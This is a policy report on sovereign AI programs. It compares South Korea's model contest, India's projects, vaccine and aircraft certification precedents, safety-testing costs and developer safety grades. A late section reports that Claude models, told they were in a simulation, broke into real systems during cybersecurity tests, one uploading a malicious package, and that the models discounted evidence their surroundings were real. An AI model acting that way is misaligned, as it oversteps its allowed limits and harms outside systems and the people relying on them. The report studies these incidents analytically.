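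The second evaluation, in August 2026, gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessments and 25 to users. Safety had no category of its own, although the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. The ministry at first named only the winners, then published every score after Motif asked it to and the other teams agreed. Choi, An and Seo (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개*, give the results:

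| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the best benchmark results, because of its user scores. Without those scores, Motif would have come second and LG last. Ryu said Motif had done less well on usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial deployments and Upstage with its links to the web portal Daum. Such scoring favors companies that already have customers, so the surviving developers may be larger as well as fewer.

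The companies that lost the contest stayed in business, though. When the government invited bids for a cybersecurity model that August, Naver Cloud teamed up with LG, and SK Telecom brought in Upstage on the day bids closed. Choi (2026) reports in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁* that the industry had expected three bidders, but there were only two. The four model developers formed these alliances for this project only.

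### The frontier program

The Korean government has since concluded that a contest among separately funded companies cannot reach the frontier. It began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ryu said the contestants themselves thought they would have to pool resources to compete at that level (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government proposed to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in return for a share of the business, with 3.9 trillion won to pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Private investors would have to match the government's money.

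Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (Kim, 2026) reports that it includes 4.6 trillion won for a world-class domestic model, covering chips, data and support for skilled people. The contest, by comparison, gives each company about 1,000 chips.

Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to match the richest American companies, even with this money. He told An (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*, that a model close to the best Chinese open models was a reasonable goal.

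The government has not decided who will build the model, but it may be a new company that brings together the leading Korean developers. The science minister told parliament in October that he had first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. He switched to a separate call for applicants because handing over so many chips might look like favoritism, as Seo (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*. An opposition lawmaker still complained that the program could give one group a monopoly. He put the program's total size at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors.

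Meanwhile the original contest continues, and the ministry plans to choose the two finalists in February 2027 and support them through that year. The finalists can then join the frontier program or concentrate on models for particular industries. Korea could end up with one large subsidized developer, or one large and two smaller ones. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the smaller models will have many users if the large one succeeds, and wonders whether the contest needs to continue.

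### India and joint models

India has backed several developers. It has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, although four of these are infrastructure programs added in the first half of 2026. At a summit in Delhi that February, it presented models from Sarvam, a startup, and BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium whose model is called Param2. The states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha also launched their own projects in the first half of the year. India's size and variety of languages give it a better case for several developers than South Korea has. But if state governments each start to want a model too, the number of developers could keep rising without any new country starting a program.

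Countries can also pool their efforts, as European countries do in OpenEuroLLM, but so far this has mostly added to national projects rather than replacing them. Spain, Germany and Italy each have a project that trains models from scratch, and Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have adapted models from the French company Mistral. A joint model reduces the number of developers only if the countries behind it stop developing their own, which is hard for a government whose reason for having a program is national control.

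Governments usually adapt commercial models, even though adapting each other's open models would spare them the negotiations. Of the 50 model projects in the index in January 2026, 43 had released their weights or said they would. The consensusdrift post counts 36 uses of a named base model, and 35 of them involve five families: Meta's Llama, Mistral, Google's Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech. Thailand started two projects based on Qwen in 2025, although Singapore had launched SEA-LION for the region's languages in 2023. The count may miss cases in which a country began with a neighbor's adapted version of Llama. The pattern could also change, since few good national models existed when most of these projects began.

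### Which designs add developers

Sovereign AI programs have added dozens of model developers worldwide, not the 184 that one might infer from the index. The number has grown mainly because many countries have each started one or two modest projects. This is easy to do because adapting existing models is cheap. A $250,000 grant is enough to qualify for the index, and almost any government can afford that. A country that wants a model that works well in its national language also has no obvious reason to stop at the number of developers its neighbor has.

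Requiring teams to train from scratch can turn companies that would have adapted a foreign model into developers of their own models, without necessarily adding new teams. The same could happen without any rule if good base models become harder to get. Meta has said that its Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Chavez reports signs that Alibaba is also becoming more closed. Meta's and Alibaba's models account for 19 of the 36 uses he counted. A government that can no longer get a new version of Llama may pay for a model of its own or switch to Gemma.

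Contests and pooled companies should reduce the number of developers that receive subsidies. Whether the others survive depends on who buys their models. South Korea is working against its own contest by setting up AI for All, a free AI service for the whole population that must use models from more than one Korean company. Seo (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표*, explains that at least half of the models in the service must be Korean ones that meet the contest's standard, and no more than 20 percent may be foreign. Providers must also draw at least 30 percent of their models from other Korean companies, so SK Telecom could not run the whole service on its own models even if they were the best.

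In the entry formula, this raises the revenue R available to domestic developers and ensures that more than one of them gets a share. Motif was part of the telecom company KT's bid for the service, which the ministry confirmed on the same day it eliminated Motif from the contest. Some Korean academics want the state to buy still more. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told Kim that public bodies should mostly stop building their own chatbots and instead buy Korean services, so that startups can build the sales record they need to win other customers.

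## What national self-sufficiency did to product safety in vaccines and aircraft

The studies of protected car and computer industries measured cost and output but contain little about safety. Vaccines and aircraft are better precedents for the claim that sovereign AI programs dilute safety, because many countries wanted to make their own and outsiders inspected what they made.

### Local vaccine production in the 1990s

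For much of the twentieth century, it was normal for governments to make vaccines. Public institutes such as the Pasteur network passed their methods on to poorer countries, and by 1997 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 55 countries produced vaccines, according to Milstien, Costa and colleagues (2009).

Many of these producers were skipping safety checks. *Global DTP Manufacturing Capacity and Capability* (Milstien, 1996) surveyed 63 manufacturers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine in 42 countries. Two of the vaccine's ingredients are bacterial toxins made harmless by the manufacturer, and WHO specified a test to check that they could not become toxic again. Fifteen percent of manufacturers did not run this test on every lot of the diphtheria ingredient, and 30 percent did not run it on every lot of tetanus vaccine. About half did not measure potency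 by WHO's method. These figures indicate risk more than harm, because a batch can be sound even if a test was skipped. The survey also found a lot of idle capacity, much as Argentina had too many car plants.

Governments could not be relied on to catch the problems either. *NRA status in the world and impact on viability of vaccine production* (Belgharbi, 2010) reports that WHO considered the regulator functional in only 20 of 52 producing countries in 1997, and in 33 of 48 by 2008. Most of that change came from better regulation, since only four countries had stopped producing. But the 15 producing countries that still lacked a functional regulator held almost half of the world's population.

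Milstien and colleagues used a stricter measure. They asked whether a regulator in a developing country could enforce good manufacturing practice, the rules on clean premises, trained staff, controlled processes and record-keeping. The number that could rose from none in 1996 to six in 2006. The researchers counted only regulators that oversaw a vaccine approved for purchase by the United Nations, so they may have missed some capable ones.

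### Why small state plants fell short

Fixed costs were part of the reason. Manufacturers use very pure water to dissolve vaccines and rinse equipment, and they once tested it only at the point of use. Stricter tests revealed occasional spikes of endotoxin, a poison that bacteria leave behind. According to Milstien and colleagues, the cause was plastic storage tanks that nobody could clean or sterilize properly, and the solution was a redesigned system of purification, pipes and monitoring. A plant needs such a system whether it makes one million doses or a hundred million. Milstien and colleagues warn that a producer without enough volume to pay for its quality controls may not be viable.

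Government ownership often made this worse. A review of Latin American laboratories for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, found buildings in poor condition, no maintenance programs and salaries too low to keep good staff. It attributed these problems to the low priority that governments gave to vaccine production. Regulators also found it awkward to discipline another part of their own government. The problem also arose in the United States, where until 1972 the body that regulated vaccines also made them, and some of the vaccines it made turned out to be too weak.

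Experts at a 1995 meeting predicted that small, inefficient state producers would lose their protected markets, according to UNIDO's *Quality Assurance, Good Manufacturing Practices and Quality Control for Vaccine Manufacture* (1997). But when Luter, Kumar and colleagues traced 27 of 31 manufacturers that WHO staff and others had assessed in 1997, they found that only four had closed (*An updated methodology to review developing-country vaccine manufacturer viability*, 2017). Of the 23 still producing, 15 had facilities that met good manufacturing practice and eight sold a vaccine approved for UN purchase. This supports the dilution argument's claim that weak entrants can stay both weak and in business for a long time.

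### India closes three of its own plants

In January 2008, India's drug controller suspended the licenses of three public vaccine plants, in Kasauli, Coonoor and Chennai. The plants were between 60 and 103 years old and had supplied much of the national immunization program. A health ministry official told Frontline that they met only two of six basic criteria in 2007. The virologist T. Jacob John replied that there had never been a problem with the vaccines, only with the plants' manufacturing conditions. *Vaccine worries* (Frontline, 2015) reprints the original coverage.

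WHO had no power to close an Indian plant, but it could stop recognizing India's regulator. The health minister, Anbumani Ramadoss, said this would have cancelled private companies' exports to UN agencies and other international buyers, worth nearly 10 billion rupees (about $250 million). The threat to those exporters forced the government to act on public plants that mainly served the home market.

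Chaudhuri (2022), in *Gutting India's Public Sector Vaccine Makers*, blames the ministry that owned the plants. The ministry had known for years that the plants did not comply, but it gave them hardly any money to upgrade and required them to seek its approval even for minor matters. The inspectors had recommended correcting the problems rather than closing the plants.

Some states ran short of diphtheria and tetanus vaccines for several months in 2008. Frontline says the closure led to deaths in many states, though it gives no number. Ghulam Nabi Azad, the next health minister, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that private manufacturers had raised prices by as much as 100 percent (Rajya Sabha's *Closure of vaccine PSUs* (2009)). He said the plants had been producing 80 to 90 percent of the vaccines, but he told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that their market share was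 negligible and their closure could not affect prices. Ministry figures given to the Lok Sabha fall between these claims. The plants accounted for about 23 percent of the ministry's vaccine spending in 2007–08, and probably for a larger share of the doses, since they sold cheaply. Two years later, the ministry's total vaccine spending was 36 percent higher.

The government lifted the suspension in February 2010. It cited the suspension's effect on supply and prices, and gave the plants three years to comply fully, according to Governance Now's *Centre revokes licences of three vaccine units*. Chaudhuri says the plants took about a decade to restart production. A new public complex meant to replace them was still unused in 2022. The Kasauli plant has since launched a vaccine against tetanus and diphtheria, with 5.5 million doses due by April 2026 (BioSpectrum India's *Health Minister launches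 indigenously developed tetanus and adult diphtheria vaccine*).

Closing the plants probably did little to make Indian children safer in 2008. A child who goes without a vaccine is usually worse off than one who gets a dose from an outdated factory. The case for enforcement is stronger over the long run, but it depends on another supplier being ready.

### How WHO prequalification works

The approval that India's exporters stood to lose is called prequalification. It began in 1987, after UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asked WHO for advice on the vaccines it was buying. It has become a chain of checks:

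1. WHO assesses the regulator in the producing country. The regulator must be able to license vaccines, oversee clinical trials, inspect factories, use a competent laboratory, check each lot before release and monitor harm after vaccination.

2. That regulator licenses the vaccine. DCVMN (2017), a network of manufacturers in developing countries, lists this among the conditions, along with the vaccine being a priority for WHO and UN agencies.

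3. The manufacturer sends WHO a dossier on its production methods, quality controls and clinical trials. The vaccine must also suit the places that will use it, for example by tolerating ordinary cold storage.

4. WHO arranges tests of samples from commercial production to see whether the manufacturer can make the same product every time.

5. A WHO team inspects the factory together with the national regulator, and so checks the regulator's work as well as the manufacturer's.

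6. If everything is satisfactory, WHO lists the vaccine and UN agencies may buy it. Many countries also accept listed vaccines without another full review.

7. WHO continues to review safety reports and production changes, and it inspects the factory again from time to time.

Olivier Lapujade of WHO says the standard review takes 270 days of WHO's own time, or about three months if WHO can rely on the work of a regulator it trusts (*Immunization strategies to prevent malaria in pregnancy*).

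The factory visits matter because tests on the finished vaccine can miss problems. Dellepiane, Griffiths and Milstien, in *New challenges in assuring vaccine quality*, give the example of the agent that causes mad cow disease. No practical laboratory test for it existed when they wrote, so manufacturers had to control which countries and tissues the cattle products they used came from.

Manufacturers that passed these checks could reach far more customers than most home markets offered. Developing countries made 12 of the 50 prequalified vaccines in 1996 and 39 of 79 in 2008. Chaudhuri counts 111 Indian products that WHO prequalified between 1993 and 2021, all but three of them from private firms. One of those firms, the Serum Institute of India, became the largest vaccine manufacturer in the world, with 28 percent of global volume. Its founders bred racehorses and used to donate retired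 ones to a public vaccine institute, which made serum from their blood. When they started their own company in 1966, they hired the institute's technical staff. So India's public plants contributed a good deal to safe vaccines, partly by training people who later worked for private manufacturers.

Some vaccine producers succeeded under state ownership. Those in Indonesia, Cuba and Brazil remained tied to the state and sold prequalified vaccines, which Milstien and colleagues attribute to cost-conscious management and governments that took regulation seriously. Cuba is also one of the few small countries to have made a prequalified vaccine. *Expanding global vaccine manufacturing capacity* finds that only 22 countries have ever done so, and five of those have fewer than 15 million people.

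### Embraer and the MA60

Aircraft certification resembles vaccine prequalification. A manufacturer gets a type certificate from its home regulator, certifying that the design meets safety rules. Other countries' regulators then decide whether to accept that finding, and may ask for more tests or changes. An airline generally cannot register a plane in a country whose regulator has not approved its design.

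Brazil's military government founded Embraer in 1969 and supported it with air force orders and protection against imported light aircraft. Embraer did not try to make everything itself, and the engines of its first plane, a small turboprop called the Bandeirante, came from Canada. The home market was too small to sustain the company, so it had to sell abroad, which required approval from foreign regulators. French, British and American regulators had certified the Bandeirante by the end of the 1970s, and American commuter airlines became important customers. Embraer later became the world's third-largest maker of commercial jets, after Airbus and Boeing.

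The same government reserved the microcomputer market for Brazilian firms, which sold mostly to captive customers at home and stayed years behind. The contrast with Embraer is useful because the same state backed both industries, but it is only one comparison, and Embraer also had an excellent engineering school nearby.

Certification does not guarantee safety. In 1991 one of Embraer's larger turboprops crashed in the US state of Georgia, killing all 23 people on board. American investigators blamed a faulty propeller control, which came from an American supplier and had a design the US regulator had approved.

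China's MA60, a turboprop that a state company developed from a Soviet design, entered service without American or European certification. China exported it mainly to African, Asian and Pacific countries that did not require either. An MA60 crashed in Indonesia in 2011, killing all 25 people on board, and three more had accidents in Indonesia and Myanmar in 2013. When Tonga accepted one as a gift that year, New Zealand suspended aid to Tongan tourism over safety concerns.

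These accidents are weak evidence about the MA60's design. Investigators of the 2011 crash mostly blamed the crew, and the airlines that bought the plane often flew to difficult airports. China's ARJ21 jet entered service in 2016, also without an American certificate, and flew for years with no fatal accident. A plane without foreign certification may be safe, but a foreign buyer has less evidence that it is.

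### Whether inspection made the difference

In both industries, the producers with the best evidence of safety were those that had to pass an outside inspection to reach customers they needed. This resembles the export discipline South Korea imposed on its carmakers, except that the foreign customer demands proof of safety as well as a good price. Outside inspection works best when the inspector does not own the producer and when failing costs the producer or its government a substantial amount of money.

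Producer size alone does not explain the pattern. China had some of the world's largest vaccine producers, but Belgharbi's 2010 presentation listed the country's regulator as not functional, which barred all of them from WHO prequalification. WHO recognized the regulator the following year. In 2018, however, Chinese authorities caught Changchun Changsheng, one of the country's biggest makers of rabies vaccine, falsifying production records for vaccine it sold domestically. The effects of size and inspection are still hard to separate, because export sales help pay for a quality system and a small producer may never be able to afford the first inspection.

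Selection could also explain the pattern. Good manufacturers are more likely to apply for approval, and countries with competent governments tend to have both good factories and good regulators. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. The survey doesn't show how the prequalified manufacturers would have done without the program.

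A cholera vaccine from Vietnam is better evidence that market access changes behavior. An international institute helped the manufacturer, VaBiotech, reformulate its working vaccine to meet modern manufacturing standards so that UN agencies might buy it. *The 30-year evolution of oral cholera vaccines* explains that WHO still could not prequalify the vaccine because it did not recognize Vietnam's regulator. So the prospect of export sales improved the product, and the lack of approval was not evidence about its safety. Along with the Indian case, this makes it likely that inspection tied to market access has an effect beyond selection, though the size of that effect is unknown.

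### Limits of the comparison for AI

The most obvious difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard for certifying an AI model. An inspector can compare a vaccine's potency with a published requirement, but there is no accepted figure for how much help with hacking is too much. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, an article from December 2025, raises the idea for medical software, which, unlike a general-purpose model, has a defined use, and testers can count its wrong diagnoses. Testing only the finished model also runs into the problem that Dellepiane and colleagues describe, since some hazards may not show up in any available test.

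Foreign regulators also have little market access to withhold. Most national models are for ministries, companies and citizens at home, whom developers can serve without a foreign regulator's permission. People abroad can download open-weight models for free. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers that offer general-purpose models there, but it does not require approval before release. Proposals for shared testing of AI models would provide an inspector, but they would still need a customer that refuses to buy models that haven't passed, as UNICEF does with vaccines.

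Unsafe AI can also harm people outside the country that built it. A weak vaccine mostly hurts children in the country that made it, so that country's government has a reason to care even if it exports no vaccines. A model that works well for a ministry could help someone attack a hospital on another continent, and the ministry might never notice. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it the way regulators can recall a bad vaccine or ground an aircraft.

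## What safety work costs and how much smaller developers do

AI developers have no agreed list of safety tests like the one the World Health Organization can give a vaccine manufacturer, so the best guide to what safety work involves is what leading companies have promised to do. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The work falls roughly into five kinds, and the dilution argument depends on whether each kind costs less for a small developer.

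### Which costs are fixed

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Someone has to design the tasks with advice from biologists or security experts, build a sealed computer system to run them in, and decide what result would be alarming. These costs are almost entirely fixed. Testers also have to bring out the model's full capabilities, because a model that fails due to poor instructions looks safer than it is. Only seven of the twelve policies commit to testing this way.

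In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to trick the model into giving harmful answers. Its cost depends on how many languages and features the model supports, and hardly at all on how many people use it.

Training safeguards into a model takes examples of requests it should refuse and harmless requests it should answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, that preparing this data takes a lot of time and labor. Some of them have firsthand experience of this from leading the work on Singapore's SEA-LION or Switzerland's Apertus.

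Monitoring after release is the only safety cost that clearly rises with use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it doesn't pay for monitoring but also can't catch abuse this way.

The cost of securing a model's weights depends mainly on who might want to steal them. A developer that is about to publish its weights has much less reason to pay for that security.

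Most national models are open-weight, so their developers avoid much of the cost of monitoring and security. The cost of the remaining safety work is largely fixed, and that work has to catch any problem before release.

### What tests and staff cost

Running an existing test is cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at April 2025 prices, and about $2 on two open-weight models. Small developers' models are usually cheap to run, so they cost less to test.

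Tests in which a model works through long tasks on its own cost more. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark of this type, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 each. It does not test safety, but testing whether a model can work its way through a company's network also takes long runs. Developers may need to repeat such tests for several versions of a model, but a national program could still afford them.

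Building a new test is harder because people have to do it. The SEA-LION team found no good test data in Lao or Khmer and had to create its own. Lu and colleagues say that adapting test questions to a country takes a lot of human expertise and can't easily be automated. Using another AI model to grade the answers doesn't remove the need for people, because someone first has to check that the model grades Lao answers well.

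Once a safety test exists, other developers can reuse it. For *IndicSafe* (2026), native speakers translated a set of safety prompts from English into 12 South Asian languages, and bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 prompts in each. An Indian startup that uses the translated prompts doesn't have to hire its own translators.

Staff are probably the largest expense, but there are few good figures for them. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, but that covers all research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The Chinese company Z.ai told one survey that its safety center had "10+" technical staff. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a safety worker, and *AI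 safety field growth analysis 2025* acknowledges guessing what fraction of some organizations' employees worked on safety.

Even developers with enough money may be unable to hire safety staff. Lu and colleagues describe the supply of experts, including red-teamers, as exceptionally thin, and warn that losing a single lead engineer can delay a frontier project by months or years. A safety team of three would be at least as vulnerable to losing one member.

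### Sharing the cost

Suppose that a decent safety effort costs 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) a year, enough to employ about 37 people at $200,000 each, including overheads. This would add 2.5 percent to the cost of a model on which a frontier developer spends $300 million. A developer that spends $5 million on adapting a model would have to spend one and a half times that amount on safety, which few ministries would approve.

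Now suppose a government divides 200 billion won equally among five teams, so that each gets 40 billion. (These are illustrative figures, not the budget of South Korea's contest.) If each team pays for its own safety effort, it spends 25 percent of its money. If the five share one effort, it takes 5 percent of the total. With n teams, a total budget B and a safety effort costing S, the share of the budget that goes on safety is

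separate efforts: n × S / B

one shared effort: S / B

A team might decide it can spare only 5 percent, or 2 billion won, which would pay for about seven people. If all five teams did this, they would together spend 10 billion won, the same as the shared effort costs, but each team's effort would be a fifth of the proper size. Much of the money would go on designing the same tests five times.

The teams can't share all the work, because someone has to train safeguards into each model and then try to break them. If 6 billion of the 10 billion won pays for things all five teams can use, such as test design and a secure place to run the tests, and the other 4 billion is specific to each model, the total is 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 billion won. That is 13 percent of the budget and about half of what separate efforts would cost.

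Commercial rivals may not want to share safety work, but a government that funds all of them can require it or run the tests itself. A program with many developers can therefore still be careful if someone organizes the sharing, though a government whose teams are competing for its money may not think to do so.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades developers

The best-known comparison of what companies do on safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. The area most relevant to the dilution argument is risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks on them.

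| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Company size explains some of this ranking. The top three companies spend enormous sums, while Mistral and DeepSeek, at the bottom, are much smaller. But Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in the world, failed on risk assessment. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ranked below Z.ai, which has about ten safety staff. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

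The grades also partly reflect how much each company discloses. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing companies that do little from those that publish little. Its survey let companies supply information they had not published, and the four that did not reply (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) ranked lowest. They may do more than their grades suggest, although a company with a good safety record would have an obvious reason to share it.

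The bigger problem for the dilution argument is that the index includes no South Korean, Indian, Emirati or Swiss developer. The institute chose companies with the most capable models on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The index therefore compares very large companies with large startups, and provides no evidence about safety work at a consortium with a $5 million grant.

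Of the companies ranked, Mistral is the closest to a national champion. It came last even though it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta declined to sign. Its ranking also matters to the countries that have adapted its models.

### Who kept the Seoul promises

A promise made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 provides a test that includes more national developers. The UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by December 2025.

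Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, and none of the three Chinese ones had. The six signatories from other countries are the most relevant here. METR looks for nine elements in a framework, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the weights, and conditions for halting a release.

| Developer | Country | Framework | Elements present (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
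| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published | 9 |
| Naver | South Korea | Published | 5 |
| Cohere | Canada | Published | 4 |
| Samsung | South Korea | Only for AI that runs on its devices | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | – |
| Mistral | France | None | – |

G42's framework has as many of the elements as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and xAI's has six. One possible reason for G42's count is that it depends on American chips, which it can get only if the US government approves. That would fit the vaccine cases, where producers took more care when they needed a foreign authority's approval. But the Technology Innovation Institute, the state body that develops the Falcon models, is also in the UAE and had published no framework.

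Naver's framework has no capability thresholds and does not commit the company to protecting its weights. It does set conditions for halting a release.

A framework is only a document, and METR says that listing one is not an endorsement. Magic, a small American startup that develops coding models, published one with seven of the nine elements. So a small developer can make commitments, though its size may well make them harder to carry out.

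Most national developers made no such promise. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, India's Sarvam and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus are not among the 20 signatories. Naver was the only one of the five original teams in South Korea's contest to sign, and it was eliminated in the first round.

### What national developers report about safety tests

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety documentation for several national models and found no documented safety measures for Typhoon, a Thai model, or for a Nordic model from AI Sweden. The 2024 technical reports on LG's EXAONE, Naver's HyperCLOVA X, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Mistral's models discussed safety, but it was unclear whether the same measures applied to later versions.

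This pattern fits the dilution argument, since the better-documented models came from companies with large AI teams. However, the sample is small, and the Thai and Nordic models were both adapted from Meta's Llama, so their developers may have assumed that Meta had already done the safety work. Typhoon's developer, SCBX, is also a big financial group that could have paid for safety tests, so if it skipped them, lack of money was probably not the reason.

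There is less evidence on India's models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the tests that Sarvam reported for its two main models. Both had a comparison of which answers people preferred, and the smaller one also had a test of Indian languages. The assessment is mainly about capability, so Sarvam may have run safety tests that aren't listed there.

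Apertus is much better documented. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, describes three stages of safety work:

1. The developers train the model to behave safely when nobody is trying to trick it, and check that it doesn't start refusing harmless requests. Only three safety tests guide this training, covering social bias, hateful language and hazardous knowledge. The developers hold back all the others, because a model tuned to a particular test will do well on it whether or not the model is safe.

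2. They run each version that might be released through standard safety and security tests.

3. People examine each of these versions by hand, and none can go out until it has passed. Independent third parties also get early access.

The project is fully open, so outsiders can download the model and study how the developers built it. The report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), has an appendix on faults the team found in existing safety tests, which is useful to other developers who use those tests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little of substance to assess in Mistral's risk assessment. A public project can therefore be more open about safety than a private company with more money.

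Despite its openness, the Apertus team keeps the criteria for its manual check secret because they could help people misuse the model. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge how strict the most important stage is.

Apertus is also far from a typical small project. Switzerland had just built a public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips, and Lu and colleagues report that training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, roughly the rate behind other costs they quote, that computing would cost about $12 million. One of the SEA-LION models needed 1,350 chip-hours, which would cost less than $3,000 at the same rate. A developer can produce an adapted model like that for less than a safety engineer's monthly salary, so paying for the model doesn't mean anyone has paid for safety work.

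### How much safety counted in South Korea's contest

A government that funds developers can reward them for safety. South Korea gave safety little weight in the first round of its contest. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, that round split its 100 points among benchmarks, experts and users, as the second round did. One set of benchmarks, worth 10 points, covered five topics: mathematics, reasoning, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety. If the topics counted equally, safety was worth two of the 100 points.

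The newspaper reports that the ten outside experts examined the development process, technical ability and originality. They could also have considered safety, since they read the teams' technical reports and training logs.

Two points could have mattered, since the three teams that survived the second round finished within two points of one another, but only if their safety scores differed. SK Telecom and LG both scored 9.2 out of 10 on the set of benchmarks that included safety. A team with a spare engineer would probably have gained more by making its chatbot more pleasant to use, because users could award up to 25 points.

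The Korean teams may still have worked on safety for legal or commercial reasons. But the ministry was already collecting the models, hiring experts and running tests, so it could have added a serious shared safety test for much less than five teams would spend building one each.

### Whether weaker models need less testing

Most national models are far behind the frontier, so their developers can reasonably argue that they don't need a frontier company's safety program. Most of the policies that METR compared follow the same principle, requiring stronger safeguards only when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. METR has also drafted a sample framework for developers of "pre-frontier" AI.

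This reply works well for many adapted models. A developer can run an existing hacking test for a few dollars and compare its model's score with those of open-weight models already available. If its model does clearly worse, spending millions on new hacking tests would be a waste. A national developer that does less safety work than Anthropic may therefore be doing enough.

The reply is weaker for specialized models, because a model that is mediocre overall can be very good at the one thing its developer trained it for. South Korea, for example, has invited bids for a model that specializes in cybersecurity.

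The argument that developers behind the frontier need less safety work also weakens over time. Most policies set thresholds by what a model can do, not by how far it trails the leader, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap to reach. A developer that stays two years behind the frontier will cross the same thresholds two years later, possibly still with ten employees. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion program could cross them much sooner.

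Some harms don't require an especially capable model. A fairly weak one can write a convincing scam message about Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, or UPI, its payment system. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) points out that most safety testing uses English, and that attackers can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by switching to a less common language. Its developers found no earlier test of whether models would help with Aadhaar fraud or UPI scams, so they built an open one.

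American companies had little reason to build such a test. National programs are more likely to build one, which counts in their favor. In this area, a small local developer may do more useful safety work than a big foreign one if it looks for local harms.

### Accidents at the richest developers

Several large developers had serious accidents in 2026, although the dilution argument assumes that they are safer than small ones. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

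Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

Before these incidents, the Future of Life Institute had also found that none of the nine leading companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. It found that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after many OpenAI employees were already using the model, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

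So well-funded developers can still be careless, and a company racing its rivals may take risks that a university consortium has no reason to take. This weakens the case for relying on a few large developers, but it doesn't show that small ones are safer. The companies had these accidents because they were testing for dangerous abilities. A developer that never runs a hacking test can't have one go wrong, but it also won't find out what its model can do.

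If anything, the accidents raise the estimate of what proper testing costs. Anthropic has far more security staff than any national developer, yet a configuration mistake still connected its models to the open internet. A small team testing a capable model on a few rented servers could easily make the same mistake and might not notice. A sealed test system is therefore one of the best things for developers to share, because it is expensive to build well and every team needs the same one.

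## What adapting a foreign model does to its safeguards

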